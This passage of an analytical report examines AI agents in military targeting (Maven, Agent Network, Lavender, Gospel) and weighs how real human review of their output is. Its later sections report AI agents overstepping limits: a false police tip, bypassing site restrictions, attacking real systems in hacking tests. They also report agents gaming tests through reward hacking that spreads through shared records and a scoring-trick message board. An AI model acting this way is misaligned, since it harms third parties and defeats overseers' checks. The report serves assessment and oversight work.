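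Maven also contains newer tools built on language models. CSIS quotes Palantir documents that describe Maven Agent Studio as providing "interactive assistants" equipped with information and tools. In a Palantir example from March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Such an assistant is an options-only agent if it decides for itself which records to search, but closer to a chatbot if it only summarises the detections a user gives it. Demonstrations and product documents can't establish how units use these tools, so an assessor inside the Pentagon would need the logs.

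Whether Maven is an agent therefore depends on the function, so each function needs its own entry in the table. A new language-model tool could move part of the platform into another cell without changing how the yellow boxes work.

The best-known figure about Maven is that about 20 people did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. It comes from exercises by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied. The corps first tested the system in August 2020, when it performed rather badly, and had made it central to its targeting by 2022. CSIS dates the comparison to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The hundredfold reduction in staff is impressive on either date, but it compares an exercise with a war. Computers, networks and sensors also improved over those twenty years, so not all of the difference is due to AI.

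James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS had estimated about 80,000 by projecting an older count forward at Palantir's claimed rate of doubling every six months. That estimate looks somewhat high, since Stanley told Congress in May that there were "over 50 thousand". These totals don't show how many people choose targets, because the Pentagon is also giving the platform to bodies such as the National Guard Bureau. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

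Much of this growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven existed. Stanley puts the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Claims about speed are harder to interpret. In the same written statement, Stanley says the technology cut targeting "from days into seconds" and cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. These must be different measurements, but Stanley does not define when either one starts or stops. A computer may match a target to an aircraft in seconds while the staff still need hours to agree on the plan.

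Officials also have an interest in the platform's success. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme with its own stable funding by the end of the financial year (DefenseScoop, 2026). The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that some sources questioned the early impact of the drive to make Maven central to command and control.

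The published totals show that US forces use Maven heavily in war, but not that it improved their decisions. None of them show how many targets the system identified correctly or how many strikes would have gone ahead without it, and a higher number of strikes could even include more mistakes.

### Agent Network

In January, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, made Agent Network one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under the strategy, the project is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department launched the project in June. Stanley's office leads it with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software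 for coordinating agents.

The Department of War's official description, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, answers some of the five questions better than others.

| Question | What the Pentagon has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The agents scan intelligence and operational systems without waiting for a request |
| Are the steps fixed? | Not disclosed, though the name and the January strategy imply that agents choose some of them |
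| Where does the output go? | To commanders, as a set of options "within seconds" |
| Does it work between requests? | Yes, continuously |
| What may it do without approval? | It does not autonomously select or strike targets; the announcement does not mention lesser actions, such as redirecting a sensor |

If this description is accurate, Agent Network is an options-only agent or a group of them. People disagree about whether to call it decision support or something new.

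The case for calling the network decision support is that the commander still decides. In Stanley's words, the network keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". It does not carry out strikes, and the commander can ignore the options it presents. It does filter what reaches the commander, but filtering data is one of the oldest functions of decision support. Maven's yellow boxes already direct attention to some vehicles and away from others. Before computers, staff officers did much the same when they chose which reports to put in the morning briefing.

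The argument that agents are a new kind of system starts from the same filtering. A commander who receives three options can't consider those that were filtered out. With a fixed tool, the staff can at least find out what it leaves out. A program that searches only for vehicles longer than four metres will miss motorcycles every time, and an officer can allow for that. An agent that chooses its own sources may miss them only on some days, when it spends its time on radio traffic instead. Richard and colleagues, who discuss Agent Network directly, argue that such systems change who decides what and who knows what, even if the same people keep their formal authority. They also warn that an operator's presence doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing the system.

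Officials say that Agent Network does not "select" targets, but that depends on what the word means. If the agents examine 5,000 detections and present three, they have selected targets in the everyday sense. The Pentagon presumably means that the agents don't make the final choice. That is the sense that matters for deciding whether Agent Network is an autonomous weapon, and on the public evidence it is not one. But the agents may still have made much of the decision before the commander sees it. They also write the options they present, and their wording could influence the commander's choice. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, the well-established finding that people choose differently when the same facts are presented differently.

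The two sides are mostly arguing about different distinctions. Agent Network is decision support because a commander decides. It is also agentic because it appears to choose its own steps, so the Pentagon should not test it as just a faster version of the yellow boxes. The comparison with staff officers is the weakest part of the case for treating it as ordinary decision support. A commander can ask an officer why a report is missing, and learns over months which officers are too cautious. The commander has less chance to learn how an agent behaves when its memory and sources keep changing.

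Measuring how much the agents shape the commander's choice would show more about the commander's freedom than a promise that a person stays in charge. Evaluators could run the network several times on the same day's data and compare the options. If the top three change from run to run, the commander's range of choice depends partly on chance. Evaluators could also remove one source and check whether the agents note the gap in the options they present. A separate team could review a sample of the detections that the agents dropped and count how many a human analyst would have forwarded.

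The January strategy is a reason to repeat the classification as the project grows, because its wording extends to the execution of attacks, where supporting a decision is hardest to distinguish from carrying it out. The June assurance covers selecting and striking targets, but an agent could do a lot without doing either. It might send a drone for a closer look, move a vehicle up a shared target list or alert an artillery unit to stand ready. Each of these actions would make a strike more likely before the commander had chosen anything.

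### Claims about "agentic warfare"

Much of the writing on military agents is by people who sell them or work with the sellers. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) announces an era of "Agentic Warfare" in which the first country to adopt agents fully will shape the century. Scale AI holds the contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype that uses agents and simulations to draft military plans. The company has been testing it with the commands for the Pacific and Europe.

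Scale AI's paper describes planning agents it is building, which are meant to produce courses of action for a staff to consider, so they would be options-only agents. The company's alerting agents go further. In one example, a ground sensor picks up a vibration and passes the location to a coordinating agent, which then orders a camera or an overhead drone to look at the spot. Redirecting the drone is an action, even though "alerting" sounds like advice, because the drone stops watching wherever it was before. The agents may also reduce the detail of data from areas they rate as less important. An attacker could exploit this by creating vibrations in one place to draw surveillance away from another.

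Scale AI is less clear about the commander's role. It says the commander still decides, but wants to move people from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they supervise and step in for the most important decisions. It also expects that some systems may need full autonomy for long periods where jamming cuts communications. These three arrangements fall on both sides of the line between advice and action. Scale AI's July 2026 paper for British, NATO and EU readers defines agency as the ability to plan, test and execute multi-step actions "under human authority", a phrase that covers both a system that needs approval for every order and one that received a single approval a month ago.

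Scale AI's claims about readiness also need care. It argues that the main obstacle is now culture and organisation, not technology, but concedes in the same paper that standard measures of AI reliability are immature and that giving commanders justified confidence in these systems is still a research problem. That is a major technical obstacle for a system that proposes military plans.

In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the traditional military staff, which dates back to Napoleon, is too slow for an age of AI agents. They compare three designs for smaller staffs that work with AI and find that the one they call "Adaptive" does best. CSIS published the study, and Stanley's office at the Pentagon, which leads Agent Network, funded it. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells such systems. Their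 proposal may still be right, but a ministry thinking of cutting its staff should want a trial by someone with no commercial interest in the result, including a test of what happens when the network fails.

Sceptics have written less. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Elise Annett and James Giordano (2025) of the National Defense University, writing in a personal capacity, object to importing commercial agents into military command. They argue that when such a system does something nobody programmed or expected, it may exceed the commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". Part of a commander's value, they add, lies in being able to slow down, and a system built for speed discourages this. They favour their own command model, in which AI assists people.

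Their charge of insubordination applies best to agents that act. An agent that only offers options does not defy anyone by searching an unexpected database, and the search may be what the staff needed. Their worry about pace applies more widely, because options that arrive every few seconds can hurry a commander even if the software never controls a weapon.

Others doubt that agents can do the work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that language models can perform only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text they produce, and so must fail at sufficiently complex tasks. Agents partly avoid this limit by working in many steps and handing calculations to other programs, and they now complete software jobs that take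 a person a week. Sikka's argument is a reason to check an agent's work, but it can't be used to identify which military tasks are too complex for agents.

People in the Pentagon also use "agent" as a promotional term. Stanley told Congress that staff had deployed over 60,000 AI agents through GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. The examples in the statement are looking up federal law and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, which a chatbot with a document search could do. A Small Wars Journal article that is enthusiastic about agents says many military products sold as AI are little more than search engines or summarisers. So the 60,000 probably include many fixed tools, some agents that only offer options and perhaps a few that act.

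Nobody outside the department can tell how many there are of each, and people inside it may not know either. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Sorting the agents by what they can change without approval would at least show which to examine first.

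## Checking whether the human decision is a real one

A decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, so an assessor who has classified a system as advisory still has to check that a person is actually deciding. A signature or a click on "approve" doesn't prove it. Staff in one office may read every case, while staff in another office with identical software approve whatever appears on the screen.

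### What a real decision needs

Suppose a visa officer's software recommends refusing an application. To make a real decision, the officer needs time to read the file, and in practice that time depends on how many files are due by the end of the day, whatever the manual allows. The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the software, such as the applicant's original bank statements. If the software has misread a date of birth, its summary will repeat the mistake.

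The officer must also know enough to disagree, which requires knowing what a genuine bank statement from that country looks like and which errors the software tends to make. And the officer must be free to refuse the recommendation without penalty. If accepting it takes one click, while overruling it takes a two-page justification and a talk with the supervisor, most officers will soon stop overruling it.

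Meeting one condition especially well rarely makes up for failing to meet another. For example, an officer who has an hour to review a file gains little from that time if the file contains only the software's own output. That officer becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver", and they note that the cause may be the system's design rather than user error.

### Trusting machines too much and too little

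In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice in a security task. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own armed forces or the enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

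In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

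Changing an answer does not always show too much trust in AI, however. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. People with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. Skill at the task therefore seems to protect people from trusting AI too much about as well as knowledge of AI does.

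In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the comparison group in 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

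The cadets also followed advisers described as well tested nearly twice as often as those described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this, but their study can't separate the effect of training from differences in who applies there.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds in total and should have received AI advice in about 524. The analysis covers 516 rounds, close to that number, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first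 answer.

Distrusting an automated system can still lead to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn report that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The opposite happened in 2003 with Patriot missile batteries, when automated tracking and identification failed and crews were in the habit of relying on the automatic settings. They report that the two resulting accidents killed three people.

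These experiments probably understate how often reviewers in a busy headquarters accept bad advice. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas targeting software usually shows its recommendation first. The advice was wrong about half the time, and a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate, because they stop checking. Participants were also under no pressure to approve more aircraft.

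### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's use of Lavender is the best-documented case of people reviewing AI recommendations in war, though the facts are still in dispute. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the system compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

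About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The officers said the army then gave blanket approval to use Lavender's lists and no longer required anyone to look at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer identified as B. described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. B. said this added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

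The content of the check was at least as bad as its 20-second length, which drew most of the attention. B. said the most common error arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Checking that the target is male can't catch that mistake, however long the check takes.

An error rate of ten per cent on a list of 37,000 would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked. That is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list and the error rate came from a small sample. The true number may also have been higher. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which would normally cause more errors. Another source said the training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives.

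The officers were also under pressure to work quickly. B. said superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets. Wood and colleagues list action bias, the tendency to act rather than wait, among the biases that decision support may make worse, and this kind of pressure would strengthen it. Two sources added that the army had decided in advance that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior militant, so officers no longer weighed how many civilian deaths to accept in each case.

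Some officers defended the system. One argued that checking every junior suspect was a poor use of scarce staff in wartime. B. trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". B.'s argument is serious, because grief and anger do distort judgement. Testing it would require an error rate for human analysts in the same weeks, and nobody has published one.

The Israeli military rejected most of this account in a statement to the Guardian, which is in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm individually. Opinio Juris'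 *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The denial that any such system makes predictions is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool learns from a list of suspected militants and a much larger population that nobody has labelled. Without a confirmed list of civilians, its developers would have had trouble measuring how often it wrongly marked a civilian as a militant.

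A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, gives a more mixed picture of the reviews. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. Before the war, they needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male. The military told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that its tools had reduced harm to civilians.

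Citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", which goes further than the evidence supports. According to the Post's figures, 20 seconds was not the general rule, but its sources also describe the check that B. described, which confirmed only that the target was male. Abraham's sources disagree about dates. The blanket approval came about two weeks into the war, yet one officer said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two.

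Two investigations, whose sources may overlap, have reported that the military loosened its checks and sometimes dropped them. Neither could establish how many strikes followed a nominal check or how many of those killed had been wrongly marked by Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't settle such claims without access to the systems. Recent writing focuses more on what the reviews were for. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, the sign-offs helped make the bombing look lawful even when nobody was making a real decision.

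Gospel, another Israeli system, marks buildings and other structures instead of people. A former chief of staff said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the system produced 100 a day. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said Gospel had helped it choose many of them.

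Some of Gospel's output is easier to check than Lavender's. An analyst who doubts that a field hides a rocket launcher can look at several years of satellite pictures, but pictures can't show whether a man belongs to Hamas. Human Rights Watch says Gospel also lists the family homes of suspected militants. Those targets are no easier to check than Lavender's, because the case for bombing them depends on the same uncertain judgement about a person.

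### More recommendations and weaker review

To illustrate the effect of volume, suppose a team has 40 staff hours a day to review recommendations from software that is wrong 10% of the time.

| | 100 recommendations a day | 1,000 recommendations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 24 minutes | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Share of errors the team catches | Half | A fifth |
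| Wrong recommendations approved | 5 | 80 |

The volume rises tenfold, and the number of approved mistakes rises sixteenfold, from 5 to 80 a day. If the team still caught half of the errors, 50 would pass, so hurried checking accounts for the other 30. To get back to 5 a day without hiring anyone, the developers would have to cut the software's error rate from 10% to about 0.6%.

The software is equally accurate in both columns, so tests of the software alone would miss the problem. The use of Lavender seems to have changed in this way. Abraham's sources said the army had used it as an auxiliary tool until the blanket approval, which turned its output into something close to an order. On paper, it was decision support both before and after the approval. An assessor should treat a system as acting, whatever its label, if its reviewers can't realistically stop its mistakes.

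Senior officers often promise both human control and speed. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, as saying in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI can cut processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both can be true if the software saves time on searching and sorting. But the promise of a human decision means very little if those seconds include the human's review.

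An assessor can test whether reviewers are making real decisions by dividing their working hours by the number of recommendations and comparing the result with the time a careful check takes. In an exercise, the assessor can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. A high approval rate by itself is ambiguous, because it can mean either that the software is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading. The assessor can therefore ask for recent refusals and find out what happened to the people who made them.

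### Approving an agent's steps

A person reviewing a target list or a visa file sees a finished recommendation, but an agent may ask for approval partway through a job, for a step whose background the approver has never seen. Suppose an agent is tidying a ministry's register of suppliers. At step 9, it wrongly concludes that two firms with similar names are the same company. At step 40, it asks permission to merge their bank details. The request looks sensible, and the attached explanation comes from the same agent that made the mistake. To see why they should refuse, the approver would have to trace the request back to step 9.

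Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, because people stop reading them after approving dozens of harmless steps. Claude Code's users approve nearly all the requests they see, which could be because they are fatigued or because the agent is reliable. Reviewing a job in small steps can also hide the harm that the steps do together. An official could approve every search, download and email in a sequence that ends up sending a confidential file outside the ministry.

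Defenders of agents can reply that a staff process is often harder to check, because officers make many decisions by telephone and people forget why they dropped an item from a list. According to the NZ Herald investigation, reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that the person who prepared the report knew. A scaffold can record every file an agent opens and automatically attach the source to each claim. It can also request approval only for the plan and for irreversible steps, so that a person makes three careful decisions a day instead of 300 quick ones.

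The reply is convincing where an organisation builds its approvals this way. In the supplier example, the approver should see the two firms' original registration records beside the request to merge them. A longer explanation from the agent would be a poor substitute. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the best designs push people to verify an output independently, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. For the most serious steps, the system could ask approvers for their own answer before showing the agent's, as the aircraft experiments did.

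Records protect people less when the harm is immediate. If an official wrongly approves the merger of two suppliers, a colleague can find step 9 in the log the next morning and separate the accounts. After a strike on the wrong house, an equally good log can only help investigators explain what happened.

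## Working out how goal pursuit changes the ways a system fails

An agent bases its next steps on its own mistakes, whereas a mistake in a system that only advises has no effect until someone acts on it. Suppose a health ministry gives its software the goal that no clinic should run out of measles vaccine this month, and the software misreads one clinic's stock of 400 doses as 4,000. If the software only advises, it proposes moving 3,000 doses elsewhere, and an official who knows that the clinic has one small fridge can reject the proposal. If it acts, it promises the 3,000 doses to six other clinics, books a van and cancels the factory order that would have supplied them. When the driver arrives to collect the doses, the six clinics are already expecting vaccine that the first clinic doesn't have.

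The same software could go wrong in several other ways:

| What goes wrong | If the software advises | If it acts |
|---|---|---|
| An early error | The official sees one odd recommendation | Later steps rely on the error |
| A loosely stated goal | The plan tells clinics to stop vaccinating when they reach their last dose, which looks absurd on paper | Clinics turn children away, and no clinic runs out |
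| A side effect | The plan uses every refrigerated van, and a colleague asks who will collect the blood samples | The blood samples spoil |
| An obstacle | The plan notes that a transfer of more than 1,000 doses needs a pharmacist's signature | The software makes three transfers of 1,000 |
| Other agents | Two regions' plans claim the same doses, and two officials argue about it | Both regions send vans |

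The middle column applies only if somebody reads the plan, and haste or automation bias may lead people to skip it. An advisory system can also be right and have no effect, as Aegis was on the USS Vincennes.

### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a job takes 100 steps, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

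| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step will look good in a ten-step demonstration, but by step 69 it is more likely than not to have made a mistake.

The calculation assumes that the job fails if any step fails, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. None of these assumptions holds for real jobs. Some steps hardly matter, such as a search that turns up nothing useful.

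Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that got every step wrong in one job out of a hundred and every step right in the other 99 would still be 99% reliable per step, but it would complete 99% of its jobs instead of 37%. METR's results for GPT-5 point to some clustering, since the model always passed some medium-length tasks and always failed others. Clustering raises the overall success rate, but it also means that a failed job will often fail again when rerun. Within a job, one error can make the next more likely, as happened when models in the simulated investment fund took over a run that had already gone astray.

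Repairing errors changes the result most. With 99% reliability per step and 100 steps, the chance of a run with no unrepaired errors is 37% without repair. It rises to 61% if the agent, or the scaffold around it, fixes half of the errors before the next step begins. Fixing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same effect as cutting every step's error rate by a factor of ten. Coding agents can make these repairs because a failed test shows them that something is wrong, which is probably one reason they manage such long software jobs.

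The vaccine agent has no such test. Nothing about a stock figure of 4,000 doses shows that it is wrong, and the agent will find the same figure in its own notes. To catch the error, it would need to check the figure against an independent source, such as the clinic's fridge capacity. It would also need to do so in time, because correcting the spreadsheet won't undo a promise that six clinics have already acted on.

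A paper process in a ministry may also have a hundred steps, and human clerks are less than 99.9% reliable. But different people carry out the steps, and any of them may know about the fridge.

### Goals that leave too much out

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a tip form. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

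The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the submission in the site's records, so there is evidence for this part of the story besides Anthropic's account.

Claude followed its instructions well. The page invited visitors to submit tips, and Claude submitted one. The instructions apparently did not make clear that a real police force might read it. An adviser with the same assignment would have written "a visitor could submit a tip about this case" and sent nothing to Philadelphia.

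People leave such things out because a human colleague wouldn't need to be told. Longer instructions help, but nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. Restricting what the agent can reach is often easier. For example, a developer can test form-filling on copies of websites. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

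An agent can cause side effects even when it reaches the right goal. The vaccine agent might supply every clinic on time but ruin a day's blood samples by taking the vans needed to transport them. It would still pass a test that only checks whether clinics have vaccine. The assessor should therefore record the state of everything the agent could change, including vehicle bookings and other departments' files, before and after a trial run, and compare the two.

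### Obstacles treated as problems to solve

A robot that looks for another way out when a door is locked passes the test for goal pursuit. But the robot can't tell from the lock whether someone lost the key or meant to keep it in. An agent's ability to work around a broken tool is useful, but it can also lead the agent to circumvent a rule.

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

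Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune, meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make this less likely. The company presents the cases as examples, so they can't show how often an agent does this.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate comes from an extreme setting, in which the model had internet access and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

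Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which a false premise contributed to the harm. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and it broke into other organisations' real systems. Every later step relied on the mistake about where Claude was. The false premise explains only part of what happened, because Mythos 5 still attacked the systems when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real.

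Anthropic reports that the models never strayed from the exercise and sometimes tried to stop it. They did harm while pursuing their assigned goal, so a search for hidden goals would not have found the problem. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, although Claude probably had no opportunity to cause one in most of those runs.

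Developers train agents to persist. Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, complains that news coverage emphasizes the models' agency and hides the people who trained them. Breunig also points out that a coding agent that gave up early and often would disappoint its users. The agents that abandoned long collection tasks had that fault. A ministry wants an agent to try a second search when the first fails, but not to look for another route to a file it has no permission to open.

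Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that the agent should not decide which of these it is facing. An agent can keep a legitimate goal while its workarounds exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto proposes that the surrounding system authorise the work again whenever the task changes materially, but "materially" is hard to define. If every new tool call counts as a material change, people will soon approve requests without reading them. If only a new goal counts, the check will miss most workarounds, because they leave the goal unchanged.

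An assessor can test for this failure by giving the agent a job that it can't finish within the rules. In the vaccine case, for example, the pharmacist could refuse to sign. The agent should then send a short message saying that the transfer is blocked, and the assessor should count how often it does.

### When agents work together

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that gave programming problems to a total of 20,111 agents in groups. One of the tests used to check the code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code that cheated the test.

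In some of the experiments, teammates shared a record of the code each had submitted, with a label showing whether it had been accepted.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

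Vaid traced the 33% figure to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Being in a team had little to do with it. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 teams that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

The 94% and 4% figures come from teams that produced their own cheats, so the gap may partly reflect that agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. Experiments with a planted cheat avoid that difficulty and still show a large effect. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the share rose to 58%, up from 17%.

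The result for rejected cheats is a problem for anyone who relies on review to repair errors. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where 59 of 172 agents saw it and then cheated. Because the next agent can still learn from rejected code how to pass, a reviewer may need to remove bad work from shared files as well as label it.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% cheated despite a warning.

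Starting each job with a fresh agent also reduces cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. New agents that took over with only the old agent's notes cheated on 39%.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may not carry over to other work.

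In an incident at OpenAI in July, agents cheated although nobody had planted the behavior. In METR's account, which Breunig quotes, an agent with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat and found a message board where other agents were doing the same. At least 1,200 agents with separate tasks used the board to work on tricking the program that scored them. As in Vaid's experiments, an honest agent could not have succeeded.

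Agents in a team can also fail without breaking any rule, because each attends only to its own part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

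The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if every diagnosis was correct and everyone else was discharged. The agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

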